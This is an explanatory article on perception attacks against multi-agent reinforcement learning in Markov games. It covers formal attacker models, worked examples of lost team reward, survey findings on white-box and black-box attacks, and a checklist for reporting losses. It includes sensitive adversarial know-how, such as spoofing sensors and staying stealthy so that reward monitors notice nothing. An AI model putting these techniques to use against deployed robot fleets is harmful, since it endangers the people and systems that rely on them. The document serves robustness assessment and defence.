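# State-Perception Attacks in Multi-Agent Markov Games and the Reward They Cost

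## True states, perceived states and reward in a Markov game

A state-perception attack targets agents that choose their actions based on what they perceive. The attacker changes an agent's perception of the state of its surroundings, but not the surroundings themselves. For example, a false position reading doesn't move a delivery robot, but it makes the robot drive as if it were somewhere else. Researchers study such attacks mostly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The damage is harder to work out when several agents share an environment, because one agent's reward may depend on what all the others do. Researchers usually model this situation as a Markov game.

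### The Markov game

Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games, also called stochastic games, in 1953. They extend the Markov decision process, a model of one decision-maker in a changing environment, to several decision-makers. Littman brought them into machine learning in 1994 with *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. He argued that a single-agent model has to treat all other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

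In a warehouse where robots fetch shelves for a packing station, the state $s$ records where every robot and shelf is and which orders are open. At each step every robot picks an action (drive forward, turn, lift), and together these make up the joint action $a$. A transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$, and a reward function $r^i(s, a)$ gives robot $i$'s reward. The word "Markov" means that both depend only on the current state and the joint action, not on how the robots reached that state.

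The definition in *Markov (aka stochastic) games* (Farina, 2024) adds a probability distribution for the starting state and a way of adding up rewards over time. If the game has no fixed end, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. Littman suggests reading $\gamma$ as the chance that the game continues after the current move. If the game stops after a fixed number of steps (its horizon), the rewards can be summed without discounting.

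A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case it depends only on the current state, and $\pi^i(a^i \mid s)$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a^i$ in state $s$. Policies can also depend on the time or on past events. With a fixed horizon the time usually matters. For example, a robot with two steps left has no reason to head for the far end of the building.

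The return is the cumulative reward of one run of the game, or episode. The value is the return an agent can expect, on average, from a given true state when all the agents follow given policies. Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the agents' policies together produce joint action $a$. In a discounted game the value for agent $i$ then satisfies

$$V^i(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\, r^i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^i(s') \Big].$$

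The value of a state is the average reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Because $\pi$ includes every robot's policy, changing one robot's policy can change the value for all the others.

In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same team reward. The warehouse is cooperative if every robot gets a point whenever any robot delivers a shelf, but not if each robot earns points only for its own deliveries. Agents with separate rewards may help or hinder each other. In the extreme case of a two-player zero-sum game, which Littman's paper treats, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Papers on perception attacks use both shared and separate rewards: *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) gives all agents one shared reward, while in *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks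 for Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) each agent maximises its own reward and the attackers try to minimise the sum of those rewards.

### One time step under a perception attack

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, divide a time step into the points at which information passes between an agent and its environment. Their paper deals with one agent, but the same division works for several:

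1. The environment is in the true state $s$.
2. Agent $i$ perceives $\hat{s}^i$, which the attacker has chosen and which may differ from $s$. Another agent may perceive something else again, or the truth.
3. Each agent draws its action from its policy at the state it perceives, $\pi^i(\cdot \mid \hat{s}^i)$.
4. The environment pays out $r^i(s, a)$ and moves to the next state by $P(\cdot \mid s, a)$, using the true state and the joint action.

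A perception attack changes only the state the robot perceives. Moving the robot, replacing its chosen action or altering its reward would be a different kind of attack.

Suppose that two robots have to lift a heavy shelf together. The shelf is in the left bay, either robot can reach either bay in one step, and the team earns 10 points once both are at the shelf. Without an attack, both drive left and the return is 10. Suppose an attacker makes robot 1 perceive the shelf in the right bay. Robot 1 drives right, while robot 2, which sees correctly, drives left. The reward is 0 because the shelf is actually on the left, and the next true state has the robots in different bays. If the attacker stops there, robot 1 drives left and the team earns its 10 points one step late, for a return of 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$. If the attacker repeats the attack at every step, the return is 0.

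The attack changes only one term in the value equation, replacing the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ with $\pi(a \mid \hat{s})$, where $\hat{s}$ lists what each agent perceives. The reward and the transition still depend on $s$, so the attack can do harm only by changing the victims' actions. If a policy would choose the same action in the false state as in the true one, the false state does not reduce the reward, however far it is from the true one.

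A three-state example in Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, takes this to its limit. A policy that was optimal without an attacker earned nothing once the attacker mixed up the states it perceived. A policy that acted at random in every state went on earning what it had earned before, since it had never used its perception in the first place. (This is hardly a recommendation for acting at random, which does worse when there is no attacker.)

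The same paper turns the point into a bound for a single agent. The loss in value, at the worst state and under the worst attacker, is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \times D.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the reward. $D$ is the largest distance between the agent's action probabilities at a true state and at any false state the attacker may substitute for it, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When $D$ is 0, the loss is also 0. However, the bound is a very loose estimate of the damage. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $D$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, while the largest possible loss is 200 times $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only when $D$ is below about 0.01.

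Some attack methods follow the same logic. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first work out which wrong action by the victim would hurt its team most, then look for a false observation that produces it. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same two stages to several compromised agents at once. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) treats uncertainty about observations as one form of uncertainty about actions for the same reason.

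The shelf example also shows that one victim's mistake can reduce the reward of agents who saw correctly. Robot 2 made no mistakes but received no reward. Lin and colleagues measured an effect of this kind in simulated battles from the video game StarCraft II, where a team of agents controls one army. When they falsified a single agent's observations, the team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%.

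How much one agent's mistake affects the others depends on how closely the game links them. In a cooperative game with a shared reward, every agent shares the loss by definition. Some tasks link agents further, such as the foraging game in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025). In its strictest version, agents can collect food only if all of them act on it at the same moment. Andam and colleagues also point out that disagreement alone can cause failure, as when two agents must intercept a moving target together but each perceives it in a different place. In the 2023 model of Lu and colleagues, by contrast, each agent's movements and rewards depend only on its own state and action, so deceiving one agent doesn't directly reduce the others' rewards. The victims are connected because the attackers have limited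 resources to divide among them. With separate rewards, an agent might even gain from another's mistake, for instance when a misled robot leaves an order for its rival to pick up.

In many simulated tasks, no agent perceives the whole state even without an attack. The robots in the warehouse simulator that Andam and colleagues use see only a patch of floor around them, between 3 × 3 and 7 × 7 squares. An attacker falsifies this partial view, using the same four steps as when the agent sees the whole state. McMahan and colleagues call the general case an observation attack, and call it a perceived-state attack when the agent would otherwise see the whole state.

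### How the idea developed

Researchers first found that image classifiers could mislabel pictures after changes too small for a person to notice. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tried such changes on deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network computes the policy. Their agents played four Atari games from the screen image. In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more, although a change that small would be lost if the image were stored in the ordinary 8-bit format. Zhang and colleagues formalized the problem in 2020 as the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary alters the state that one agent observes, but the environment moves on from the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with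 Learned Optimal Adversary*, showed that neural networks are not the only source of the vulnerability. They computed an agent's policy for a small grid world exactly, without a neural network, and let the adversary shift the agent's perceived position by one square. The shift repeatedly sent the agent into a trap, so it never reached its goal.

Work on state-perception attacks against multiple agents began at about the same time, with the StarCraft experiments of Lin and colleagues in 2020. Zhou and Liu (2022) later introduced a general model, the "State-Adversarial Stochastic Game", in *RoMFAC*, and Han and colleagues introduced another, the "State-Adversarial Markov Game". Han and colleagues argue that the single-agent theory does not simply carry over, because each member of a team can perceive a different false state, whereas a lone agent has only one perceived state at a time. Research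 on single agents has also continued. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker still sees the true state and the agent sees only the altered one.

### Where false perceptions could come from

Some false perceptions occur without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong position, because satellite positioning is noisy, and hits a wall. The noise changes the car's perceived position but not its true one. A worst-case analysis also covers such errors if they stay within the limits it sets for the attacker, though ordinary noise will seldom be as harmful as an error chosen by an attacker.

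A deliberate attack could start at a sensor or on a data link. Andam and colleagues compare one of their attackers, who can disturb the agents' readings without seeing them, to someone who spoofs GPS or LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Their other attacker resembles an intruder on a communication line who can read a message before changing it. Agents that share what they see can also be attacked by a teammate. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) considers a malicious team member that misleads another through the messages it shares.

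The attacker may also alter the objects being observed, without tampering with sensors or links. Huang and colleagues mention paint on a road that confuses a self-driving car's lane-keeping. In *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the attackers change how objects under their control appear, for example by disguising worthless ones as valuable targets. Every agent that looks at such an object gets the same or a similar false picture.

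Studies of reward loss mostly assume that the attacker already has access, so they don't show how easy these attacks would be against a real fleet of robots. Andam and colleagues explicitly assume that the adversary can alter observations, and ask only what it could do with that ability.

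## Specifying what the attacker can falsify

In the shelf example, the team lost one point when the attacker deceived robot 1 for one step, and all ten when it deceived the robot at every step. Any estimate of the lost reward therefore depends on what the attacker can do. Researchers have proposed several formal models of the attacker. They all use the time step described above, but they differ in which agents the attacker may deceive, which false states it may show them and what limits it.

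### The State-Adversarial Markov Game

Han and colleagues start from a cooperative Markov game and give every agent its own adversary. In the notation used so far, their State-Adversarial Markov Game is the tuple

$$G = (\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, r, \mathcal{B}, P, \gamma, \Pr(s_0)).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of joint actions, $r$ the shared reward and $\Pr(s_0)$ the distribution of the starting state. The new element is $\mathcal{B}$, which contains an admissible set $\mathcal{B}^i_s$ for every agent $i$ and true state $s$. This set consists of the states that adversary $i$ may show its victim when the true state is $s$.

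Han and colleagues give an example with two agents and three states. When the true state is $s_1$, one adversary can show agent 1 either $s_1$ or $s_2$, and the other can show agent 2 either $s_1$ or $s_3$. In one of the four possible combinations, agent 1 perceives $s_2$ and agent 2 perceives $s_3$, so both are wrong and they disagree.

The adversary's policy $\chi^i(\hat{s}^i \mid s)$ is the probability that it shows $\hat{s}^i$ when the true state is $s$. The adversary reads the true state, while its victim sees only what the adversary shows it. If $\chi(\hat{s} \mid s)$ is the probability that the adversaries together produce the list of perceived states $\hat{s}$, the value is

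$$V_{\pi,\chi}(s) = \sum_{\hat{s}} \chi(\hat{s} \mid s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\pi,\chi}(s') \Big].$$

The outer sum, over what the agents perceive, is new. The worst-case value $\bar{V}_\pi(s)$ is the lowest value of the joint policy $\pi$ under any $\chi$ within the admissible sets.

The true state always belongs to the admissible set, so an adversary can choose to do nothing, and the worst-case value never exceeds the value without an attack. Adding false states to the set can lower the worst-case value but can't raise it. An assessor will therefore tend to overstate the danger by admitting implausible false states and understate it by leaving out plausible ones.

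### Two related models

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) also gives every agent an adversary, in a model called the Markov game with state perturbation adversaries. Each adversary chooses an action $b^i$, and a perturbation function $f$ turns the true state $s$ and that action into the perceived state, $\hat{s}^i = f(s, b^i)$, which must lie within $\epsilon$ of $s$. In the basic version all agents have the same $f$ and $\epsilon$, but each agent can also have its own pair, which would suit a fleet in which some robots have better sensors than others.

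Each agent in this model has its own reward $r^i$, and its adversary receives $-r^i$. Robot 1's adversary therefore gains only by lowering robot 1's reward, and it might choose a false state that helps robot 2.

He and colleagues also let the rewards and transitions depend on the adversaries' actions $b$. Taken literally, this covers attackers who disturb the environment as well as the agents' perception of it. The model describes a pure perception attack only if the reward and the transition rule do not depend on $b$.

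In their 2023 paper, Lu and colleagues split each time step into two halves. The attackers first put each victim into a "delusional" state, and then the victims act. This split is mainly used to calculate the best attack backwards from the end of the game. The model is distinctive in having a separate group of attackers, any of whom can attack any victim at a cost, and in allowing attacks to fail. In one version, the chance of deceiving a victim rises with the resources spent on it, and a deceived victim perceives a randomly chosen false state. The attackers in this version can choose how hard to attack each victim, but not which false state it perceives.

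| | Han and colleagues | He and colleagues | Lu and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | One for the whole team | One per agent | One per victim; attackers minimise the sum |
| What the victim gets wrong | The state of the whole game | The state of the whole game | Its own state |
| Attackers | One per agent | One per agent | Any number, free to choose victims |
| Limit on the attack | Admissible set | Distance $\epsilon$ | Budget of resources |
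| Length of the game | Unlimited, discounted | Unlimited, discounted | Fixed number of steps |
| Victims' policies | Chosen with the attack in mind | Chosen with the attack in mind | Optimal for the game without an attack |

The last row matters a lot when comparing results. In Lu and colleagues' model, the victims don't know that attackers exist, so their losses are those of unprepared agents.

### Why partial observability is not enough

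Researchers already had a standard model of teams with imperfect information, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). In a Dec-POMDP, the agents share one reward, but none of them sees the state. Each agent receives an observation drawn from a fixed probability distribution $O(o \mid s)$ and has to act on its own observations. A warehouse robot whose sensor mistakes aisle 3 for aisle 4 one time in ten would fit this model.

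Han and colleagues prove that their game becomes a Dec-POMDP once the adversary's policy is fixed. The proof simply sets $O(\hat{s} \mid s) = \chi(\hat{s} \mid s)$ and leaves everything else alone. (With separate rewards, the same step would give a partially observable stochastic game, the counterpart of a Dec-POMDP for agents with different interests.)

They also prove that if the fixed adversary relabels the states one-to-one, the game becomes another Markov game. Suppose that the robots always perceive aisle 4 when they are in aisle 3, and the other way round. They have lost no information, because each false state still corresponds to exactly one true state. The new game has the old rewards and transitions under new names:

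$$r_{\text{new}}(\chi(s), a) = r(s,a), \qquad P_{\text{new}}(\chi(s') \mid \chi(s), a) = P(s' \mid s,a).$$

Robots that learn under the new labels can do as well as before, but those that learned their policies under the old labels may do terribly. In another of Han and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose between two actions. The team earns a point in state 1 if both choose the same action, and in state 2 if they choose different ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a team that always gets this right has a value of 100. If the adversary swaps the two states, the same team always gets it wrong and has a value of 0.

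If the agents knew that the swap was permanent, they could reverse their rule and get back to 100. But an adversary that can respond to their new policy would stop swapping, and the value would fall to 0 again. Each of the two observation rules has its own best policy, and the two policies contradict each other. A Dec-POMDP takes the observation rule as given and looks for a policy to suit it. In a worst-case analysis the observation rule depends on the policy, so no single Dec-POMDP or relabelled Markov game describes the problem. (Han and colleagues go on to show that no policy need be best in every state at once.)

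To prove that their game has an equilibrium, He and colleagues assume that $f(s, \cdot)$ is one-to-one, meaning that in any given true state, different adversary actions produce different perceived states. This condition is easy to confuse with relabelling. They write that deterministic adversaries then only permute the states, which would mean that the agents lose no information. This doesn't follow, because if $f(s,b) = b$ and $\epsilon$ is large enough, an adversary that always plays the same $b$ shows its victim the same state everywhere, and the victim can't tell any of the true states apart.

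If the game is already a Dec-POMDP without an attacker, the adversary can falsify only the agents' partial observations, as in the work of Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, and in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An assessor then has to decide what the adversary can see. One of the adversaries that Guo and colleagues train bases its false observations on the agents' real ones, so it may lack information that Han's adversary, which reads the true state, would exploit.

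### Small errors or any false state

Most experiments with neural networks limit the attacker to small errors, usually with an $\ell_\infty$ ball, so that no coordinate of the observation may change by more than $\epsilon$. Han and colleagues use this limit in their experiments. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) also uses it, to model small, bounded sensor errors in robots that plan routes across a grid. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a norm limit to rule out an attacker who replaces the whole observation. An $\ell_2$ ball instead limits the overall length of the change. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a single-agent paper, allows either ball.

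The size of $\epsilon$ means little without its units. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies the limit to raw coordinates, before the victim rescales them, so the same $\epsilon$ may be tiny in one environment and huge in another. Guo and colleagues use an $\epsilon$ of 0.2 on three StarCraft maps but 0.05 on a fourth.

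The choice of norm also matters, particularly when observations have many coordinates. For an observation with $d$ coordinates, an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains changes with an $\ell_2$ length of up to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, which is ten times $\epsilon$ when $d = 100$. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* limits attacks to an $\ell_\infty$ ball, but its guarantee that an agent's preferred action won't change holds within an $\ell_2$ radius. Such a guarantee covers every permitted attack only if its radius is at least $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$.

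Assuming that errors are small makes sense for faulty sensors, or for an attacker who has to avoid notice. It makes less sense for an attacker who controls a data link and can send any position, and little sense in small games where the states are just labels, such as Han and colleagues' two-state example, in which the adversary can show either state at any time. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, the best defences built on diffusion models (neural networks trained to remove noise from data) can weaken norm-limited attacks on single agents even when $\epsilon$ is large. If so, a team could pass a demanding test against norm-limited attacks and still be vulnerable to other false states.

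A ball can also contain observations that no real state would produce. If one coordinate is 1 when a robot carries a shelf and 0 when it doesn't, raising it from 0 to 0.2 is a small change, but the coordinate is never 0.2 in a real state. Han and colleagues' definition excludes such observations in principle, since every perceived state has to be a member of $\mathcal{S}$. Andam and colleagues assume only that the attacker knows the numerical range of the observations, which wouldn't rule out 0.2. I expect this to matter most in environments with many yes-or-no features, where a network may react oddly to values that never appeared in training.

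### Victims and attackers

Han and colleagues and He and colleagues let the adversaries deceive every agent. Zhou and Liu let them deceive $M$ of the $N$ agents, so that the probability of a joint action becomes

$$\prod_{j=1}^{M} \pi^j(a^j \mid \hat{s}^j) \prod_{j=M+1}^{N} \pi^j(a^j \mid s).$$

The State-Adversarial Markov Game can express the same thing by giving agents $M+1$ to $N$ admissible sets that contain only the true state.

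Attacking every agent gives the lower worst-case value, and the assessor doesn't have to guess which agents are exposed. For this reason, Guo and colleagues attack all the agents at every step, calling this the most extreme case. But an attacker in the field may have reached only one robot, or may hold back to avoid detection. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports attacks on all agents and attacks on one agent separately, which I think is better practice when there is enough compute.

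When an attack targets only some agents, the victims can be chosen at random or by the attacker. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* chooses them at random so that a lucky selection doesn't inflate the results. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025), the attacker picks the most important agent and adapts its choice as the game goes on. An average over random victims estimates the harm from compromising an arbitrary agent, but it is a poor estimate of the harm from an attacker who can choose.

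The number of victims may matter more than the size of the errors. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives an upper bound on harm that grows with the square of the number of victims but only linearly with the error size $\epsilon$. The actual harm may grow differently, and the bound applies to violations of safety limits, not to lost reward.

The number of attackers often makes no difference. To find the worst attack on a fixed joint policy, Han and colleagues merge all the adversaries into one that chooses every false state. Merging them doesn't change the result, because the adversaries all observe the same true state and have the same objective, and a joint plan is easy to split into one instruction per victim.

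It does matter when the attackers have different aims, as in He and colleagues' model, or separate resources. In Lu and colleagues' 2023 paper, each attacker has its own budget, and each pairing of attacker and victim has its own cost. In one of their simulations, the cost grows roughly with the cube of the distance between the two, so an attacker far from every victim can achieve very little. In their 2024 paper on camouflage, all the attackers share one budget. A shared budget is at least as dangerous as separate budgets with the same total, since the attackers can use it wherever it does the most harm.

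### What the attacker knows

Andam and colleagues compare attackers by the information they need. From the most to the least, an attacker might have:

1. the agents' policies, including the weights of their neural networks (a white-box attack; the others are black-box attacks);
2. the environment in which the agents trained, so that it can train a substitute policy and look for false observations that fool both the substitute and the original;
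3. records of what the agents observed and what they did, from which it can learn to imitate them;
4. the agents' observations, but not their actions;
5. no information from the agents at all, only the ability to disturb their observations.

Andam and colleagues study the last two cases. Neither attacker sees actions, rewards, policies or the training environment, and neither can query a policy to see how it responds. Even the weakest attacker knows how many agents there are, how many numbers each observation contains and what range they fall in. Andam and colleagues also tabulate eight earlier attacks on teams. All eight assume access to observations, actions and rewards, and five also assume access to the policies.

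An attacker that observes nothing has to choose how to falsify the state without knowing the true state or how the agents will respond. In Han and colleagues' terms, it is a fixed adversary, so the agents face a Dec-POMDP. Andam and colleagues' experiments show that such an attacker can still do damage.

An attacker's prior knowledge is separate from its access during the attack. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, the attacker prepares using only recordings of the task being done safely, possibly by someone other than the victim, but it reads the victim's observation at every step of the attack.

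The case for assuming full knowledge is that it gives a limit. For given admissible sets and a fixed joint policy, no attacker can push the value below the worst-case value, whatever it knows. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defends white-box attacks as an audit that can expose weaknesses a milder test would miss. Andam and colleagues argue for assuming less because few real attackers would have the weights of a deployed policy, so a successful attack with little information applies to many more situations. I find both arguments convincing, but they support different conclusions. A successful low-knowledge attack shows that the danger is realistic, but a failed one shows very little, because someone else may find a better method that needs no more information.

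### When and how often the attacker can strike

A norm limit normally applies to each step separately and doesn't restrict how many steps the attacker can target. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, for example, the attacker changes the observations at every step of the episode.

In 2023, Lu and colleagues considered two kinds of budget. In one, each attacker receives all its resources at the start and can save them for later. In the other, the budget refills at every step and leftovers are lost, as with a device that harvests energy and has a small battery. A budget for the whole episode makes timing important, because an attacker that can act at only one step would rather wait for a chance to cause a mistake that the victim can't undo. The attacker's choice then depends on its remaining budget as well as the true state, so a policy of the form $\chi(\hat{s} \mid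 s)$ is no longer enough. Lu and colleagues therefore add the unspent budget to the state in their calculations.

The attacker may also act while the agents are still learning. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), which deals with a single agent, the attacker randomly draws a false transition rule before training starts, and the victim learns a policy suited to it. Lu, Liu and colleagues test their attack both during and after training in *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Andam and colleagues argue for studying attacks after training, since an attacker can't always interfere with training. The effect of these attacks is also easier to measure, because the policies stay the same with and without the attack, so any difference in value comes from the false perceptions.

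The effect of the one-to-one relabelling can depend heavily on its timing. Agents need not lose any reward if two states are swapped throughout training and deployment, but they can lose all of it if the swap begins after training or ends when training does.

### A checklist for reports

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes its attacker by knowledge, capability and objective. The attacker tries to make the agents break safety limits while keeping their reward nearly unchanged, so that anyone monitoring the reward notices nothing. A successful attack of this kind would look harmless if measured by lost reward alone, so the objective matters even in a study of lost reward, where it seems obvious and is easy to forget.

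A report on the reward lost to a perception attack should state:

- whether the agents share a reward, whether they would see the whole state without an attack, and how the rewards add up over an episode;
- which false states the attacker can show each victim, with the norm, radius and units if the limit is a ball, and whether a false observation has to match a possible state;
- whether the attack affects anything besides perception;
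- how many agents are victims, and whether chance, the experimenter or the attacker picks them;
- how many attackers there are, and whether they share aims and resources;
- what the attacker knows beforehand and what it can read at each step;
- at how many steps it can attack, whether it can save unspent budget, and whether its attacks always succeed;
- whether the attack takes place during training, after it or both;
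- what the attacker wants, including anything it gives up in order to stay hidden;
- whether the victims prepared for an attack, and whether they can use past observations as well as the current one.

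## Measuring the reward lost

Even when the attacker is fully specified, "the reward lost" can mean several things. An assessor runs the agents with and without the attack and must choose how to compare the two returns. That choice can change which attack looks worst, and sometimes whether there seems to be any loss.

### Five measures

Episodes can start in different states, so the comparison normally uses an average over them:

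$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s_0} \Pr(s_0)\, V_\pi(s_0), \qquad J(\pi,\chi) = \sum_{s_0} \Pr(s_0)\, V_{\pi,\chi}(s_0).$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of the joint policy $\pi$ without an attack, and $J(\pi,\chi)$ is its expected return against adversary $\chi$. The simplest measure is the absolute loss,

$$L(\chi) = J(\pi) - J(\pi,\chi).$$

The absolute loss is in units of reward, which is ideal when a point represents something concrete, such as a delivered shelf. Absolute losses aren't comparable across tasks that score differently, so to compare those tasks an assessor can use the fraction of the unattacked return that the agents keep under attack, $J(\pi,\chi)/J(\pi)$.

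Neither number separates a clever attack from mere noise. Agents with wrong readings often do badly even if nobody chose the readings. A random control $\nu$ gives the same victims random false perceptions of the same budget, and the loss beyond the random control is

$$L(\chi) - L(\nu) = J(\pi,\nu) - J(\pi,\chi).$$

These three measures describe a particular attack. The worst-case value describes the policy, given the admissible sets:

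$$J_{\text{wc}}(\pi) = \min_{\chi} J(\pi,\chi).$$

The worst-case loss is then $J(\pi) - J_{\text{wc}}(\pi)$. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive upper bounds on this loss for single agents. They also correct the bound of Zhang and colleagues, whose constant was slightly too small. The corrected bound is $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the shift in the agent's action probabilities, averaged over the states that the unattacked agent visits. This average can be much smaller than the maximum used in the original bound, but the factor multiplying it is no smaller, so the bound is still very loose.

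The fifth measure is the loss per unit of budget, $L(\chi)/B$. The budget $B$ might be the number of victims, the number of attacked steps, the error size $\epsilon$ or the resources spent.

### The two-state game in full

In the two-state game of Han and colleagues, two agents each choose action $a_1$ or $a_2$. They should choose the same action in state 1 and different actions in state 2. The next state is state 2 after a step that earns a point and state 1 after a step that earns nothing. The discount factor is again 0.99. The game is small enough to work out every measure by hand.

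One optimal policy has agent 1 always play $a_1$, while agent 2 plays $a_1$ in state 1 and $a_2$ in state 2. The team earns a point at every step, so from either state its value is

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100.$$

If the adversary swaps the two states in both agents' perceptions, agent 1 still plays $a_1$. Agent 2 plays $a_2$ in state 1, where it should match agent 1, and $a_1$ in state 2, where it should differ. The team never earns a point, so its value is 0. This is also the worst-case value, because no reward in this game is negative.

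Agent 1 ignores what it perceives, so deceiving it alone does not reduce the team's reward. Deceiving agent 2 alone removes all 100 points. An attacker who can deceive only one agent therefore removes all of the reward or none of it, depending on which agent it chooses, and deceiving both does no more harm than deceiving agent 2. Which agent matters depends on the policy as well as the game. If the roles are swapped, so that agent 2 always plays $a_1$ and agent 1 responds to the state, the team still earns 100 without an attack, but the attacker must deceive agent 1 to reduce the reward.

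A random control shows agent 2 one of the two states at each step, picked by a fair coin toss. Whatever the true state, agent 2 chooses correctly half the time, so the team earns half a point per step on average and its value is 50. Noise therefore accounts for half of the worst-case loss, and targeting accounts for the other half.

More generally, suppose that the adversary swaps agent 2's perception with probability $e$ at each step. With probability $1-e$ the team earns a point and goes to state 2, and with probability $e$ it earns nothing and goes to state 1. This is true in both states, so they have the same value $V$:

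$$V = (1-e)(1 + 0.99V) + e\,(0 + 0.99V) = (1-e) + 0.99V.$$

Solving this gives $V = 100(1-e)$. The formula agrees with the earlier results at $e = 0$, $e = 1/2$ and $e = 1$.

| What the adversary shows | Value | Absolute loss | Fraction kept | Loss beyond random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth to both agents | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| The wrong state to agent 1, always | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
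| A random state to agent 2, always | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| The wrong state to agent 2, at a random 10% of steps | 90 | 10 | 90% | 5 |
| The wrong state to agent 2, always | 0 | 100 | 0% | 50 |

The control in each row targets the same victim at the same steps as the attack. In the fourth row's control, for example, agent 2 sees a random state at 10% of steps, which lowers the reward by 5 points.

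A swap at step $t$ loses the team $0.99^t$ points and causes no further loss, because the team's value is 100 from either state. Swaps at the first ten steps reduce the total by 9.6 points, slightly less than one each.

In larger tasks, the loss need not be proportional to the attack budget $\epsilon$. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, 95.8% of robots trained by a standard method reached their goals without an attack. Under one of the paper's attacks, 72.5% did at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and 42.5% at $\epsilon = 0.3$. The share fell by 23 percentage points over the first 0.2 and by another 30 over the next 0.1. Extrapolating linearly from the loss at 0.2 would have badly underestimated the loss at 0.3, so it is better to report the loss at each budget tested.

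### Team totals and single agents

When agents have separate rewards, each agent $i$ has its own loss $L^i(\chi)$, and the sum of these losses can be small even when some of them are large. If a misled warehouse robot misses five orders and a rival picks them all up, the total loss is zero, but the first robot's owner has lost five orders. The assessor should report each agent's loss, or at least the largest, next to the total.

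The worst-case value also needs more care. Han and colleagues point out that if each adversary tries to hurt only its own victim, the adversaries are themselves playing a Markov game, and there may be no single attack that is best for all of them. "The" worst case is then not well defined. The assessor can still ask for the largest loss in total, or for the largest loss that all the adversaries together could inflict on a given agent. These are different questions, and the answers to the second can't simply be added up:

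$$\max_\chi \sum_i L^i(\chi) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_\chi L^i(\chi).$$

The right-hand side lets the attacker use a different attack against each agent, though only one attack can take place at a time.

### Percentages of negative rewards

Han and colleagues trained agents to withstand false perceptions and report that, under a trained adversary, the agents' mean reward was up to 54.02% higher than with other methods. The figure matches their exchange-target task, in which each of two agents must reach a landmark that only the other agent knows. Their policy scored −50.23 on this task and a policy trained with the standard method MAPPO scored −109.26, a difference of 59.03 points, or 54% of 109.26.

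This percentage depends on where zero lies. The episodes last 25 steps, so giving the team a bonus of 8 points at every step would add 200 points to every score. It wouldn't change which policy is better, or by how many points, because the agents would get the bonus whatever they did. But the scores would now be 149.77 and 90.74, and the same policy would be 65% better. With a bonus of 40 points per step it would be only 6.6% better. (In a task where agents can end an episode early, such a bonus could change their behaviour.)

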